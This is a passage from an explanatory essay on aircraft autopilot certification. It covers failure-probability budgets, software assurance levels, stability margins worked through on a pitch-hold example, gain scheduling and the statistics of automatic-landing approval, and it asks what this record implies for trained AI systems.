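# Autopilot certification: how far it depends on analyzable control laws and a bounded task

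## What certifying an autopilot requires

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls so that the aircraft holds or follows something the crew has selected, such as a pitch angle, a heading, an altitude or a path down to a runway. Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that the design meets its safety rules, and an airliner may not carry an autopilot in service without it. Over the decades, authorities have let autopilots do more and more. One explanation is that engineers could analyse the rule that moved the controls, the job was narrow, and the physics of flight was understood well enough to model. If that is right, the aviation record is little reassurance about AI systems that people train instead of design and use for almost anything.

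### The feedback loop and the people who approve it

Feedback control is familiar from a car's cruise control. The driver sets 100 km/h. A sensor measures the actual speed, the controller subtracts it from the set speed, and the throttle opens beyond its cruising position in proportion to the difference:

extra throttle = K × (set speed − measured speed)

On a hill the car slows, the difference grows, the throttle opens further and the car regains most of the lost speed. A control law is a rule like this, written as equations that turn sensor readings and commands into movements of the controls. The constant K is called the gain. The car slows too much on every hill if K is too small, but if K is too large and the engine responds a little late, the car overshoots, slows too far and overshoots again. An engineer who knows the car's mass and the engine's delay can calculate in advance which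 values of K avoid this.

An autopilot uses the same kind of control loop, with gyroscopes and elevators in place of the speedometer and throttle. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) groups it with the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, and automatic thrust control. Pilots supervise all this equipment. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, an autopilot is intended to relieve the crew of some of their control functions, and at least one pilot should monitor it at all times. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, the rule specific to autopilots, also requires that pilots get a visual and an audible warning after the autopilot disengages, and that overpowering it by force on the controls not create a hazard.

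The FAA's rules for large aircraft are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS-25, which mostly agrees with part 25. Where the two differ, a manufacturer that wants approval from both agencies must meet both or negotiate an exception, as the FAA explains in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). That rulemaking made the latest revision to the section on system safety, which is numbered 25.1309 in both codes. The section's basic criteria date from 1970.

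### One in a billion

Section 25.1309, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the code), has two main requirements. Equipment that matters for safety must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions", and failures with worse effects must be rarer. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers and sorts failure conditions into five classes. The last column below shows the assurance level, or how rigorous development must be, that the software standard DO-178C attaches to each class.

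| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few others | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
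| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion flight hours, looks like a measurement and is closer to a budget. In the 1960s the British authority was working out how to certify Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

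10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed under the whole scheme have had an acceptable service record, so even the part of certification that looks most mathematical rests partly on experience.

Test flights can't verify the figure, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to accumulate them. Analysts instead calculate it from the failure rates of components, assuming that the failures are independent, an assumption they have to justify. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A worked example in the FAA's guidance shows a further limit. On a flight of two and a half hours, one component has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing, and a second has a 1 × 10⁻⁵ chance of having already failed without anyone noticing.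 Both failures together would be catastrophic, and multiplying their probabilities gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, which is within the allowed limit. The design still does not comply, because once the hidden failure is present, the other failure alone would cause a catastrophe, and its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour exceeds the ceiling of 10⁻⁵.

### Software has no failure rate

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break, but a coding error is present in every copy from the first flight and does harm whenever the triggering input occurs. The FAA therefore distinguishes an error, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, from a failure, which is an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended. For simple equipment, engineers can look for errors with tests that completely characterise its performance. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA acknowledges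 that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

Development assurance fills that gap by requiring developers to give evidence about how they built the system. The more severe a possible failure, the more evidence they must give. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its 2024 plan for AI in aircraft, describes the same five levels matched to the same five classes. An autopilot function that could destroy the aircraft if it malfunctioned is assigned Level A, and a function that could at worst give the crew a little extra work is assigned Level D.

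Developers usually get software approved by following DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. They turn what the system must do into high-level software requirements, then refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They also maintain traceability, which means documented links in both directions between each safety requirement and the design and code that meet it. For the disengagement warning, for example, an inspector should be able to start from the rule and find the software requirement that both warnings start within a stated time, the code that starts them, and the test that timed them. The inspector should also be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves, and code that can't be traced this way is a finding against the developer.

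Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, including those for handling abnormal inputs, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage, and it is stricter at higher levels. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code permits a manoeuvre only if the autopilot is engaged *and* the aircraft is below 100 feet. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with a different condition false each time. With ten conditions joined in that way, the minimum is eleven tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024, so engineers consider the criterion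 demanding but practical.

When the requirement-based tests leave some code unexecuted, the developer has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Coverage cannot reveal a wrong requirement, because code that implements it faithfully still passes. Engineers are supposed to catch those errors earlier, when they validate the requirements at the system and aircraft levels.

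Certified flight software usually has no mathematical proof behind it. A supplement to DO-178C covers formal methods, which prove properties of programs, but the evidence for a Level A program ordinarily comes from careful process, reviews and well-chosen tests. The control law may be open to full mathematical analysis even though the code around it is not.

### The premise, and four properties people run together

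*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) bases safety assurance on an assumption implicit in these requirements, that "correct behavior of a system can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation". NASA and Honeywell researchers produced the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. It examines systems that adjust themselves in flight and treats any use that violates the assumption as raising issues that someone must evaluate. It does not claim that such a system cannot be certified.

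Wilkinson and colleagues first used the word "deterministic" for what certified systems must be, as people often do, but later dropped it. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. Every physical system has some noise in its sensors and electronics, and ordinary multithreaded programs can interleave their threads differently from one run to the next. Designers manage this variation in thread order by making sure the whole calculation finishes before its deadline. A system that adapts, meanwhile, may still be deterministic, depending on where the adaptation happens.

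Analyzability is a stronger property. A system is analyzable if people can derive its behaviour from its design across a whole range of conditions, including ones they haven't tested. The cruise-control equation is analyzable. A system is opaque if people cannot derive or explain its behaviour from its internal workings. Whether a system changes in use is a separate matter. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which developers train beforehand and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Each new version of a learned system can go through assurance before anyone flies with it. This is impossible for a learning system, so assurance has to cover the learning process.

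A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to data. Once the weights are frozen and the arithmetic is fixed, the same input in the same state always gives the same output. The network is then as deterministic as a lookup table, so determinism does not distinguish it from older flight software.

Wilkinson and colleagues' report describes a neural network whose output could be bounded mathematically even though its weights were hard to interpret. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and fuel sensors respond nonlinearly, so engineers had no formula for converting sensor signals into a fuel quantity. They conventionally used a very large table computed from a detailed model of the fuel system. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates instead trained a small neural network on data from the same kind of model, checked it against separate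 data, and froze it. The network needed far less computing than the table. Its weights bore little resemblance to the physics of a tank, and the developers could not have explained them one by one. But they could show mathematically that the output stayed within acceptable bounds between the test points, which was what mattered for safety. The small size of the task helped, and the example does not show that the same analysis would work on a network with millions of inputs.

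A controller that changes in use is harder to predict, but the same report has examples showing that prediction can still be possible. Many autopilots use gain scheduling, which means switching between control settings that engineers computed in advance for different speeds, heights and configurations. Such a controller changes its behavior without learning anything. Some controllers that do adapt in flight come with mathematical guarantees about their stability.

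### Three conditions and two questions

No single author is known to have set out the argument about autopilots in full, but its parts have identifiable sources. It holds that each extension of an autopilot's authority rested on three conditions:

1. The control law was analyzable.
2. The task was bounded, with stated inputs, outputs, limits and success criteria.
3. Engineers had a model of the physical environment that was good enough to calculate with.

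The best support for the first condition, an analyzable control law, is a remark in the FAA's roadmap that conventional assurance techniques assume the designer can explain every aspect of the design. That explanation depends on a link from requirements to design, which training a neural network breaks. The regulations are looser, though. Section 25.1309 does not mention equations. The closest requirement in the eCFR is in section 25.1302, which requires equipment behaviour relevant to operations to be "predictable and unambiguous", but that section concerns equipment the crew uses. US rules also do not set a stability margin (how much extra gain or delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable). The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI but finds the existing software guidance inadequate. So if an analyzable control law is necessary, it is because of the available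 methods of showing compliance, and the FAA describes its own guidance on 25.1309 as one acceptable method, not the only one.

*Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, from the FAA VAIL Project, gives a clear example of the second condition, a bounded task. It concerns systems that can take control from a pilot in danger. The project limits each system to one piloting function, such as not hitting the ground, because it says the work of checking a system grows exponentially with its complexity. It gives no figures, so the exponential claim is best read as a rule of thumb. A narrow task also limits the ways a system can fail, which the FAA illustrates with equipment that predicts windshear (a sudden change of wind). The software may be complex, but it can go wrong in only a few ways that matter: a false alert, misleading information, or no prediction at all.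 An assessor can list these failures without understanding how the software works. To some extent, then, a bounded task can make up for a design that is hard to analyse, so the three conditions are not fully independent.

The same guidance contains tables of weather and flight conditions with probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. A crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing has a probability of one in a hundred per flight, or three in a thousand on newer data. The strongest gust that the structure must withstand has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Ordinary icing has a probability of 1, so the analyst must assume it. There is no accepted figure for air colder than −70 °C, and an applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 must supply and defend it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, and lets analysts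 assume that the crew acts correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Since a pilot also stands by to take over from the autopilot, human supervision could arguably be counted as a fourth condition that the argument leaves out.

If an authority approved a system that lacked one of the three conditions, that condition was not necessary, at least for that kind of approval. That older autopilots met all three is weak evidence by itself that each was necessary, because their designers may have had no other way to build one. Whether the three conditions together are sufficient depends on the goal. An aircraft system could meet all three, be certified and still kill people, in which case the conditions were sufficient for approval but not for safety.

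## Pitch hold: showing that a control law is stable before flight

Pitch hold is about the simplest thing an autopilot does. The pilot sets the nose at some angle to the horizon and engages the mode. A gyroscope measures the angle, and when it drifts from the set value, the autopilot moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down) in proportion to the error. The loop works like cruise control, and too high a gain makes the nose swing up and down just as it makes a car's speed oscillate. An engineer can calculate how close the loop is to oscillating before anyone flies the aircraft.

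### Gain margin and phase margin

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop open and feeds in an artificial pitch error that varies as a sine wave. The aircraft's pitch angle soon varies at the same frequency, but with a different amplitude and a delay. The output amplitude divided by the input amplitude is the loop's gain at that frequency. The delay is the phase lag, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle.

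A lag of 180 degrees is the dangerous one because it makes the correction push the nose the way it is already going. The autopilot subtracts the measured angle from the selected angle, and a wave half a cycle late is upside down, so subtracting it adds to the original. The oscillation dies away if the wave comes back smaller than it went out, continues if it comes back the same size, and grows if it comes back larger.

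Two numbers measure how far the loop is from that point. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before a wave with a 180-degree lag came back at full size. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB), where 6 dB is a factor of two and 20 dB is a factor of ten. The phase margin is how much more lag could be added, at the frequency where waves come back at full size, before the total lag reached 180 degrees.

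### A worked loop

Take an invented aircraft in which a steady pitch error of one degree eventually makes the nose move at K degrees per second. The aircraft needs about half a second to build up that rate, and the sensor, computer and actuator together add a delay of a tenth of a second. In control engineers' notation the loop is

L(s) = K e^(−0.1s) / (s(0.5s + 1))

For a wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, each factor has its own effect. The lone s in the denominator is there because a rate of pitching has to accumulate into an angle, which divides the size by ω and costs 90 degrees of lag. The bracket is the aircraft's half-second sluggishness. The exponential is the pure delay, which leaves the size alone and adds 5.73 degrees of lag for each radian per second. Together:

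size = K / (ω √(1 + 0.25ω²))

lag = 90° + arctan(0.5ω) + 5.73° × ω

With K = 1, the wave comes back at its original size when ω = 0.91, or about seven seconds per cycle. The lag there is 90 + 24.5 + 5.2, or about 120 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 60 degrees. The lag reaches 180 degrees at ω = 4.33, where the wave comes back at less than a tenth of its original size. The gain could therefore rise about tenfold before the loop becomes unstable, which is a gain margin of about 20 dB.

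Now let the aircraft fly faster. The force from a given elevator movement grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed the same movement has four times the effect, and K becomes 4 although nobody has touched the autopilot. (A real aircraft's half-second lag would change too; the example holds it fixed.)

| Airspeed | K | Full-size frequency (rad/s) | Phase margin | Gain margin | Extra delay before instability |
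|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 1 | 0.91 | 60° | 20 dB | 1.16 s |
| 1.4 × | 2 | 1.57 | 43° | 14 dB | 0.48 s |
| 2 × | 4 | 2.50 | 24° | 8 dB | 0.17 s |
| 3.2 × | 10.3 | 4.33 | 0° | 0 dB | none |

The loop is still stable at twice the speed, but it overshoots much more. If the pilot selects a ten-degree pitch change, the nose reaches nearly 11 degrees at the original speed and about 15 at double speed before coming back. At a little over three times the original speed, the nose keeps oscillating and never settles.

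The control law is "analyzable" in the sense that those few lines of algebra cover every airspeed in the range and show before flight where the design fails and by how much.

### How much margin is enough

In 1975 the US military set minimum stability margins in its specification for flight control systems, MIL-F-9490D. Over the normal range of operating speeds, it required a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees for oscillations slower than the airframe's first bending mode but faster than about one cycle in 17 seconds. The minimums were 4.5 dB and 30 degrees for slower oscillations, and 8 dB and 60 degrees at frequencies where the structure itself bends. With the customer's approval, a contractor could instead derive margins from a study of its own tolerances, but these had to be at least half the standard ones. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008)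 replaced that edition and directs new designs to an industry standard, SAE-AS94900.

At double speed, the example loop's gain margin of 8 dB meets the requirement, but its phase margin of 24 degrees falls far short. An engineer who checked only how far the gain could rise would have accepted the loop.

The required margins came from experience and lay in the range that earlier successful aircraft programmes had used, but engineers did not fully agree on them. For loops tested on the ground at zero airspeed, one recommendation was 6 dB, a factor of two, and another was 12 dB, a factor of four. The margin has to cover errors in the mathematical model, manufacturing tolerances, wear, maintenance mistakes, and years of small modifications that are harmless individually but together change how the aircraft responds. Engineers can calculate the margin a design has, but the amount required is based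 on past service, as is the one-in-a-billion budget for catastrophic failures.

Analysis also reveals stability margins that testing usually misses. If engineers raise the gain in a test until the aircraft starts to oscillate, they normally find the lowest-frequency mode that goes unstable but not the margins at higher frequencies. The military therefore expected contractors to demonstrate most margins by calculation. This is good evidence for the argument's first condition, at least in military practice since the 1970s.

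### Gain scheduling

To fix the speed problem, the autopilot's gain must fall as the elevator grows more effective. If the autopilot moves the elevator a quarter as far for the same error at twice the speed, K returns to 1 and both margins are restored. Gain scheduling does this with a stored table that holds one set of gains for each flight condition. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains why this keeps verification manageable.

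At any one fixed condition, the control law is an ordinary controller with constant gains. Engineers can calculate its margins, simulate it and fly it at the condition for which they chose the gains. If they change one set of gains, the results for the others remain valid. They can therefore verify the control law by solving many small problems with methods they already know.

The length of the list depends on how quickly the margins shrink between entries. In the worked loop, a gain set that starts with K = 1 keeps its 45 degrees of phase margin until the airspeed has risen by about 36%, so three sets would cover a doubling of speed. Covering four altitudes and three flap settings as well would take 36 sets. Jacklin holds that a fine enough grid can handle virtually any set of flight conditions that engineers define beforehand, but the method works only if the aircraft's operation can be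 divided into few enough regimes. A wing can be damaged in infinitely many ways, and no stored table covers them all, so researchers have worked on controllers that adapt in flight.

### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The equations above are linear, so twice the error produces twice the correction, without limit. A real elevator has stops, and its actuator has a top speed. When the autopilot commands more than the actuator can deliver, the actuator is saturated. An actuator at its maximum rate falls behind the command, which affects the loop much as extra delay would. The example loop can tolerate more than a second of extra delay at its original speed, but only 0.17 seconds at double that speed. A loop with adequate margins for small corrections can therefore still oscillate after a large upset.

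The 1975 specification required contractors to include the major nonlinearities in their analysis. They could repeat the linear calculation for small elevator movements, where slack and friction matter most, and for large ones, where rate limits matter most, or they could run a simulation that included the limits. Linear analysis normally represented structural bending better, while simulation handled saturation better.

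Scheduling also leaves gaps. Stability calculations at two neighbouring points do not cover the conditions between them unless someone has checked how fast the margins change from one point to the other. The calculations also treat each condition as constant, although an aircraft in a steep dive may pass through several in seconds while its gains are changing. Engineers can close most of these gaps with a finer grid and simulations of the transitions, but stability at each point does not guarantee stability throughout the flight.

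A model can also leave out a part of the aircraft that affects stability. When technicians first installed a new autopilot with stick steering in a B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate during ground tests at 4.2 cycles per second. The oscillation grew until the autopilot disconnected itself. The aircraft was standing still, so aerodynamics played no part. The feedback loop ran through the column and the sensor that measured the pilot's force on it. Engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter and moving the sensor, and they concluded that the stability analysis should include the column's inertia and the feel system. Ordinary physics was enough to analyze the loop, but engineers discovered that it needed analysis only by testing the real aircraft.

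### What the civil rule requires

The civil autopilot rule specifies outcomes and sets no required margin. The current text, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, prohibits the system from producing hazardous loads on the aircraft or hazardous deviations from its path in any flight condition appropriate to its use. This applies both in normal operation and after a malfunction, assuming the pilot starts to correct within a reasonable time. Engaging the system or switching modes may cause only a minor disturbance, well within the crew's abilities. Disengaging it in rare or abnormal conditions may cause a larger disturbance, possibly with non-fatal injuries, but recovery may not demand exceptional skill or strength. The system must also keep the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range.

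The stability criterion is in the FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which says an autopilot should control the aircraft "without divergent or perceptible sustained nuisance oscillation". It should also perform at least as well as a pilot would at a similar task. A test pilot may judge whether it does, drawing on experience with similar equipment. A manufacturer will normally have calculated stability margins long before the test flight, but the civil standard describes how the aircraft should behave and leaves the method of achieving this fairly open.

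The FAA expects applicants to combine analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. Applicants assess failures mainly by analysis, because it supplies the probabilities. They use simulators for conditions too dangerous to seek out in flight, such as severe turbulence and severe windshear. Flight tests cover representative weights, balance positions, configurations and phases of flight, and include rough air when the opportunity arises. They also show how severe a failure is when the aircraft's response varies or when safety depends on a pilot noticing the failure. Failures with a projected probability below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour need no flight demonstration, regardless of severity.

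Jacklin describes simulation as progressing from desktop models to models with nonlinear aerodynamics, then to tests with the actual flight computer in the loop, and then to a moving cockpit with a test pilot inside. A mistake that one stage cannot expose, such as the one with the B-52's column, may show up at the next.

The FAA distinguishes three patterns of malfunction. In a hardover, a control runs quickly to its full travel. In a slowover, it drifts away from the right position, and the crew may take a while to notice. In an oscillatory failure, it swings back and forth. Stability margins don't protect against a hardover, because they describe a loop whose sensor and actuator are both working. Protection comes from limits on how far the autopilot can move the controls, duplicate channels and monitors, and the pilot.

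The test procedure specifies how long the pilot must wait before responding to a failure. Testers introduce the failure at the most critical combination of weight, balance, speed and configuration. For a hardover, they normally allow at least one second for recognition. In climb, cruise or descent, the pilot then waits three more seconds before acting, to represent someone whose attention was elsewhere. On an approach, this further wait is one second, because a crew near the ground is assumed to be watching closely. The pilot must then restore normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre.

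Those seconds determine how low the autopilot may be used. On an approach without vertical guidance, pilots must normally switch off a system that has no built-in protection against its own failures before descending below 50 feet above the runway or twice the height lost in the worst failure, whichever is higher. If the aircraft loses 60 feet in that failure, the limit is 120 feet.

### Whether the first autopilots were analysed

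The argument under test covers *each* extension of an autopilot's authority, but it fits the earliest ones poorly. Time's *Iron Pilot* reported the first commercial installation, a Sperry automatic pilot in an Eastern Air Transport Condor, in the early 1930s. The Army and Navy had by then been experimenting with the device for several years. According to Bissell's *History of Automatic Control*, classical control, the body of theory that includes gain and phase margins, emerged during and just after the Second World War. Engineers had already studied stability in the nineteenth century, and Nicolas Minorsky analysed the automatic steering of ships in the 1920s. A designer at Sperry could therefore have done some calculations, but a regulator could hardly have routinely demanded the margins described above.

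The limited evidence available suggests that people checked these autopilots by trial. According to the Evening Post's *Test for Robot Pilots* (1937), a New Zealand newspaper item, each automatic pilot spent two hours on a laboratory machine before going into an airliner. The machine reproduced yaw, pitch and turn more severely than in ordinary service, while the autopilot recorded the force it exerted against the motion. This tested whether a particular unit worked, but did not establish how much more gain or delay the design could tolerate on a particular aircraft.

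A short newspaper item is weak evidence about an approval process, and reporters would probably not have noticed a stability calculation if a manufacturer had submitted one. The wording of later rules is at least consistent with their having grown out of adjustment and trial. An older version of the American autopilot rule, reproduced on the aviation website Pilotfriend, required that the system be "designed and adjusted" so that it could not produce hazardous loads or deviations, but did not specify a method of analysis. The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) already relied on the pilot to begin correcting within a reasonable time, and today's rule still does.

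So the claim is probably false if it means that someone analysed every control law mathematically before an authority approved it. A weaker version still holds, in which early autopilots used laws simple enough that an engineer could have analysed them, and later engineers did analyse the laws of their successors. But a law's simplicity can't justify approval on grounds of stability if nobody has checked that the law is stable. Approval of the first airline autopilots most likely rested on bench tests, flight experience and a pilot who could take over, with enough height in cruise to recover from a fault.

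## Automatic landing: reaching one in a million from a hundred test landings

A pilot who takes over from a faulty autopilot just before touchdown has almost no height in which to recover, and in thick fog cannot see enough of the runway to land by hand. An autopilot used in fog must therefore land safely almost every time, and authorities want evidence of this before they approve it.

Automatic landing is a narrow task. An instrument landing system (ILS) transmits two radio beams: the localizer, which marks the runway's extended centreline, and the glide slope, which marks a descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot steers to stay on both. At 140 knots, an aircraft on that path descends at about 12 feet per second, which is too fast for most landing gear at touchdown, so near the ground the autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent. This manoeuvre, called the flare, begins at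 a height measured by a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground. In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose pointed partly into the wind, so the autopilot must also turn the nose into line with the runway just before the wheels touch.

The wheels should then touch inside an imaginary box on the runway. A small error in height can move the touchdown point a long way, because an aircraft on a three-degree path travels 19 metres forward for every metre it descends.

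### From blind-landing experiments to passenger service

Britain set up its Blind Landing Experimental Unit at two air force stations at the end of the Second World War, according to a former member's account, *The development of Automatic Landing*. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained that the unit gave automatic landing priority over better approach aids because ILS was about to come into general use and would make bad-weather approaches easier. Early ILS beams were not accurate enough near the ground, so the system that the unit's superintendent, Charnley, described in *Blind Landing* used ILS for most of the approach and then switched to a radio altimeter and a magnetic cable laid on the ground.

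Military aircraft got the equipment first. In March 1964 a British minister told Parliament that the air force's Mark 2 V-bombers and Argosy transports already had fully automatic landing (Hansard, 1964). The systems for two airliners, the Trident and the VC10, still needed extensive trials to meet civil safety standards, and the minister expected them to be usable in poor visibility by 1969.

The Trident's approval came in stages. On 3 June 1965 Britain's Air Registration Board approved its autopilot for automatic flares. The trade journal item *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) recorded that a Trident with eighty passengers made an automatic flare at Heathrow a week later. The weather was fair, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The FAST Museum in Farnborough dates the first truly blind landing on a scheduled passenger flight to 4 November 1966.

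The French have a rival claim. According to *Trident Autoland*, another forum thread, an Air Inter Caravelle made the first commercial landing in actual Category IIIa conditions on 9 January 1969. Category IIIa is the mildest grade of Category III, which covers thicker fog than Category II, where the pilot must see the runway lights by a set low height or abandon the landing. The two claims may rest on different definitions of a blind landing. The Caravelle was also unusual in getting approval with a single autopilot channel, partly because it was easy to flare. Other airliners needed duplicate channels.

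### How the FAA described the beam and the air

The FAA published criteria in an advisory circular, *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968), and revised them in *Automatic Landing Systems (ALS)* (1971). Applicants could propose another method of showing compliance. Approval at first covered Category II operations, and manufacturers and airlines also wanted to use automatic landing in clear weather. The FAA encouraged this as a way to gather data for Category IIIa. It considered service experience essential to any move to worse visibility, so it never intended analysis alone to be enough.

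The "known environment" for automatic landing was partly built and maintained to fit the calculations. Both circulars required the localizer beam to line up with the runway centreline to within 10 feet. Receivers express distance from the beam as a small electric current, and on that scale the circulars allowed 5 microamps for bends in the beam and another 5 for the receiver's own error. These were two-sigma figures, meaning that errors following a bell curve would stay within them 95.5% of the time. If the beam at the test airport was worse than this, the applicant could subtract the excess from the flight results. This kept a crooked beam from counting against the autopilot, but the evidence then covered only airports with beams that met the tolerances.

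The FAA specified headwinds of up to 25 knots, tailwinds of up to 10 knots and crosswinds of up to 15 knots, along with wind shear of 8 knots per 100 feet over the last 200 feet of descent. An aircraft descending at 12 feet per second could therefore lose 16 knots of headwind in about 17 seconds.

In 1968 the FAA asked only for "moderate turbulence", which two applicants could have interpreted differently. In 1971 it added a spectrum, which specifies how much of the turbulence consists of slow swells and how much of quick jolts. An engineer generates the gusts by passing random noise through a simple filter, which gives them this spectrum:

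gust power at frequency ω ∝ σ² × (L/V) / (1 + (ωL/V)²)

Here σ is the typical gust strength, L is a length representing gust size, and V is the aircraft's speed. For gusts along the runway and across it, the FAA set L at 600 feet and σ at 15% of the mean wind in that direction. In a 15-knot crosswind, σ for the sideways gusts is therefore 2.25 knots. At 140 knots the aircraft covers 600 feet in 2.5 seconds, and that time is the filter's only setting. For vertical gusts, L was about 30 feet and σ was a constant 1.5 knots, because their effect on the landing was small.

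On a two-sigma basis, the circulars also required touchdowns to fall within a stretch of runway 1,500 feet long, with the aircraft's centreline within 27 feet of the runway's. A system could meet either requirement and still miss on one landing in 22. So in 1971 the FAA also required a computer analysis to show that landing outside a larger box was "improbable", though the circular gave no figure for that term. The box began 200 feet past the runway threshold and ended where the pilot could still see four rows of the touchdown-zone lights, which are 100 feet apart and extend for 3,000 feet. The outer wheels had to stay at least five feet inside the edges of a runway 150 feet wide.

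### The box and its probabilities today

The current European rule, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), has almost the same box. It begins at 60 metres (200 feet) and ends at 823 metres (2,700 feet), where the fourth row of lights from the end would be. The outer wheels may be up to 21 metres (70 feet) from the centreline, which leaves five feet to the edge of a 150-foot runway. The important change since 1971 is that each limit now has a probability per landing.

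| Event | "Average" | "Limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before 60 m | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown beyond 823 m | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
| Touchdown beyond 914 m | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structure's design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

For the "average" test, everything varies as it would in service, including wind, weight, balance, beam errors and equipment tolerances. For the "limit" test, the analyst fixes one variable at its worst value and lets the rest vary. The permitted probability is ten times higher, but the test can still be much harder to pass. Suppose that one landing in a thousand takes place with the aircraft's balance at its forward limit, and that the autopilot lands short on one in 2,000 of those. They add only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to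 the average, which is within the allowance. With the balance fixed at the forward limit, however, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, or fifty times what EASA accepts. The limit test thus stops a system from passing merely because its bad conditions are rare. (For wind, EASA adjusts the permitted figure according to how often the wind reaches that strength.)

The terrain before the runway also matters, because a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below. EASA lists three features at real airports: a runway that slopes by 0.8%, a hilltop runway with ground climbing toward it at 12.5%, and a sea wall with a six-metre step 60 metres before the threshold. An aircraft approaching the hilltop runway at 70 metres per second descends at about 3.7 metres per second, while the ground below it rises at nearly 9. The altimeter reading therefore falls more than three times as fast as the aircraft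 does. Even with every component working correctly, a flare based on that reading could start too early or pull up too hard.

The FAA's current counterpart, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, also contains wind models for simulation. Applicants may use European criteria that the two agencies have agreed are equivalent.

### What a hundred landings can show

EASA notes that applicants have typically flown about a hundred test landings. Suppose all of them end inside the box. If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of a hundred successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so with 95% confidence the miss rate is below about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

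To bring the bound down to one in a million by test landings alone, the applicant would need three million landings without a miss, about 30,000 times as many as the hundred in the test program. At fifty a day, that would take 164 years.

But a landing gives more than a hit or a miss. Engineers can measure where the wheels touched, and the scatter of those points contains information about landings that did not happen. Suppose that touchdown points follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred in the middle of the box. The middle is 381 metres from either end, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million times. The largest acceptable standard deviation is therefore

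381 m ÷ 4.75 ≈ 80 m

A hundred landings are enough to estimate a standard deviation fairly well. To be 95% confident that the true value was below 80 metres, an applicant would need to measure about 71 metres or less. The older requirement, which fitted two-sigma scatter within 1,500 feet, was much weaker. It allowed a standard deviation of 114 metres, at which about one landing in 2,300 would fall short of the same box and about one in 2,300 would overshoot it.

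The calculation is sensitive to both the average touchdown point and the shape of the curve. If the average is 40 metres from the middle of the box, the miss rate at the nearer end rises about tenfold. The shape matters even more, because the calculation uses scatter near the middle to predict events in the tails, where the hundred landings provide no data. Suppose that 999 landings in a thousand have a standard deviation of 70 metres, and that in the remaining one some unusual wind triples it. The miss rate at each end would then be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 35 times the allowance. About nine test programmes in ten would include no such landing, so their results would look excellent.

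### What the simulation adds

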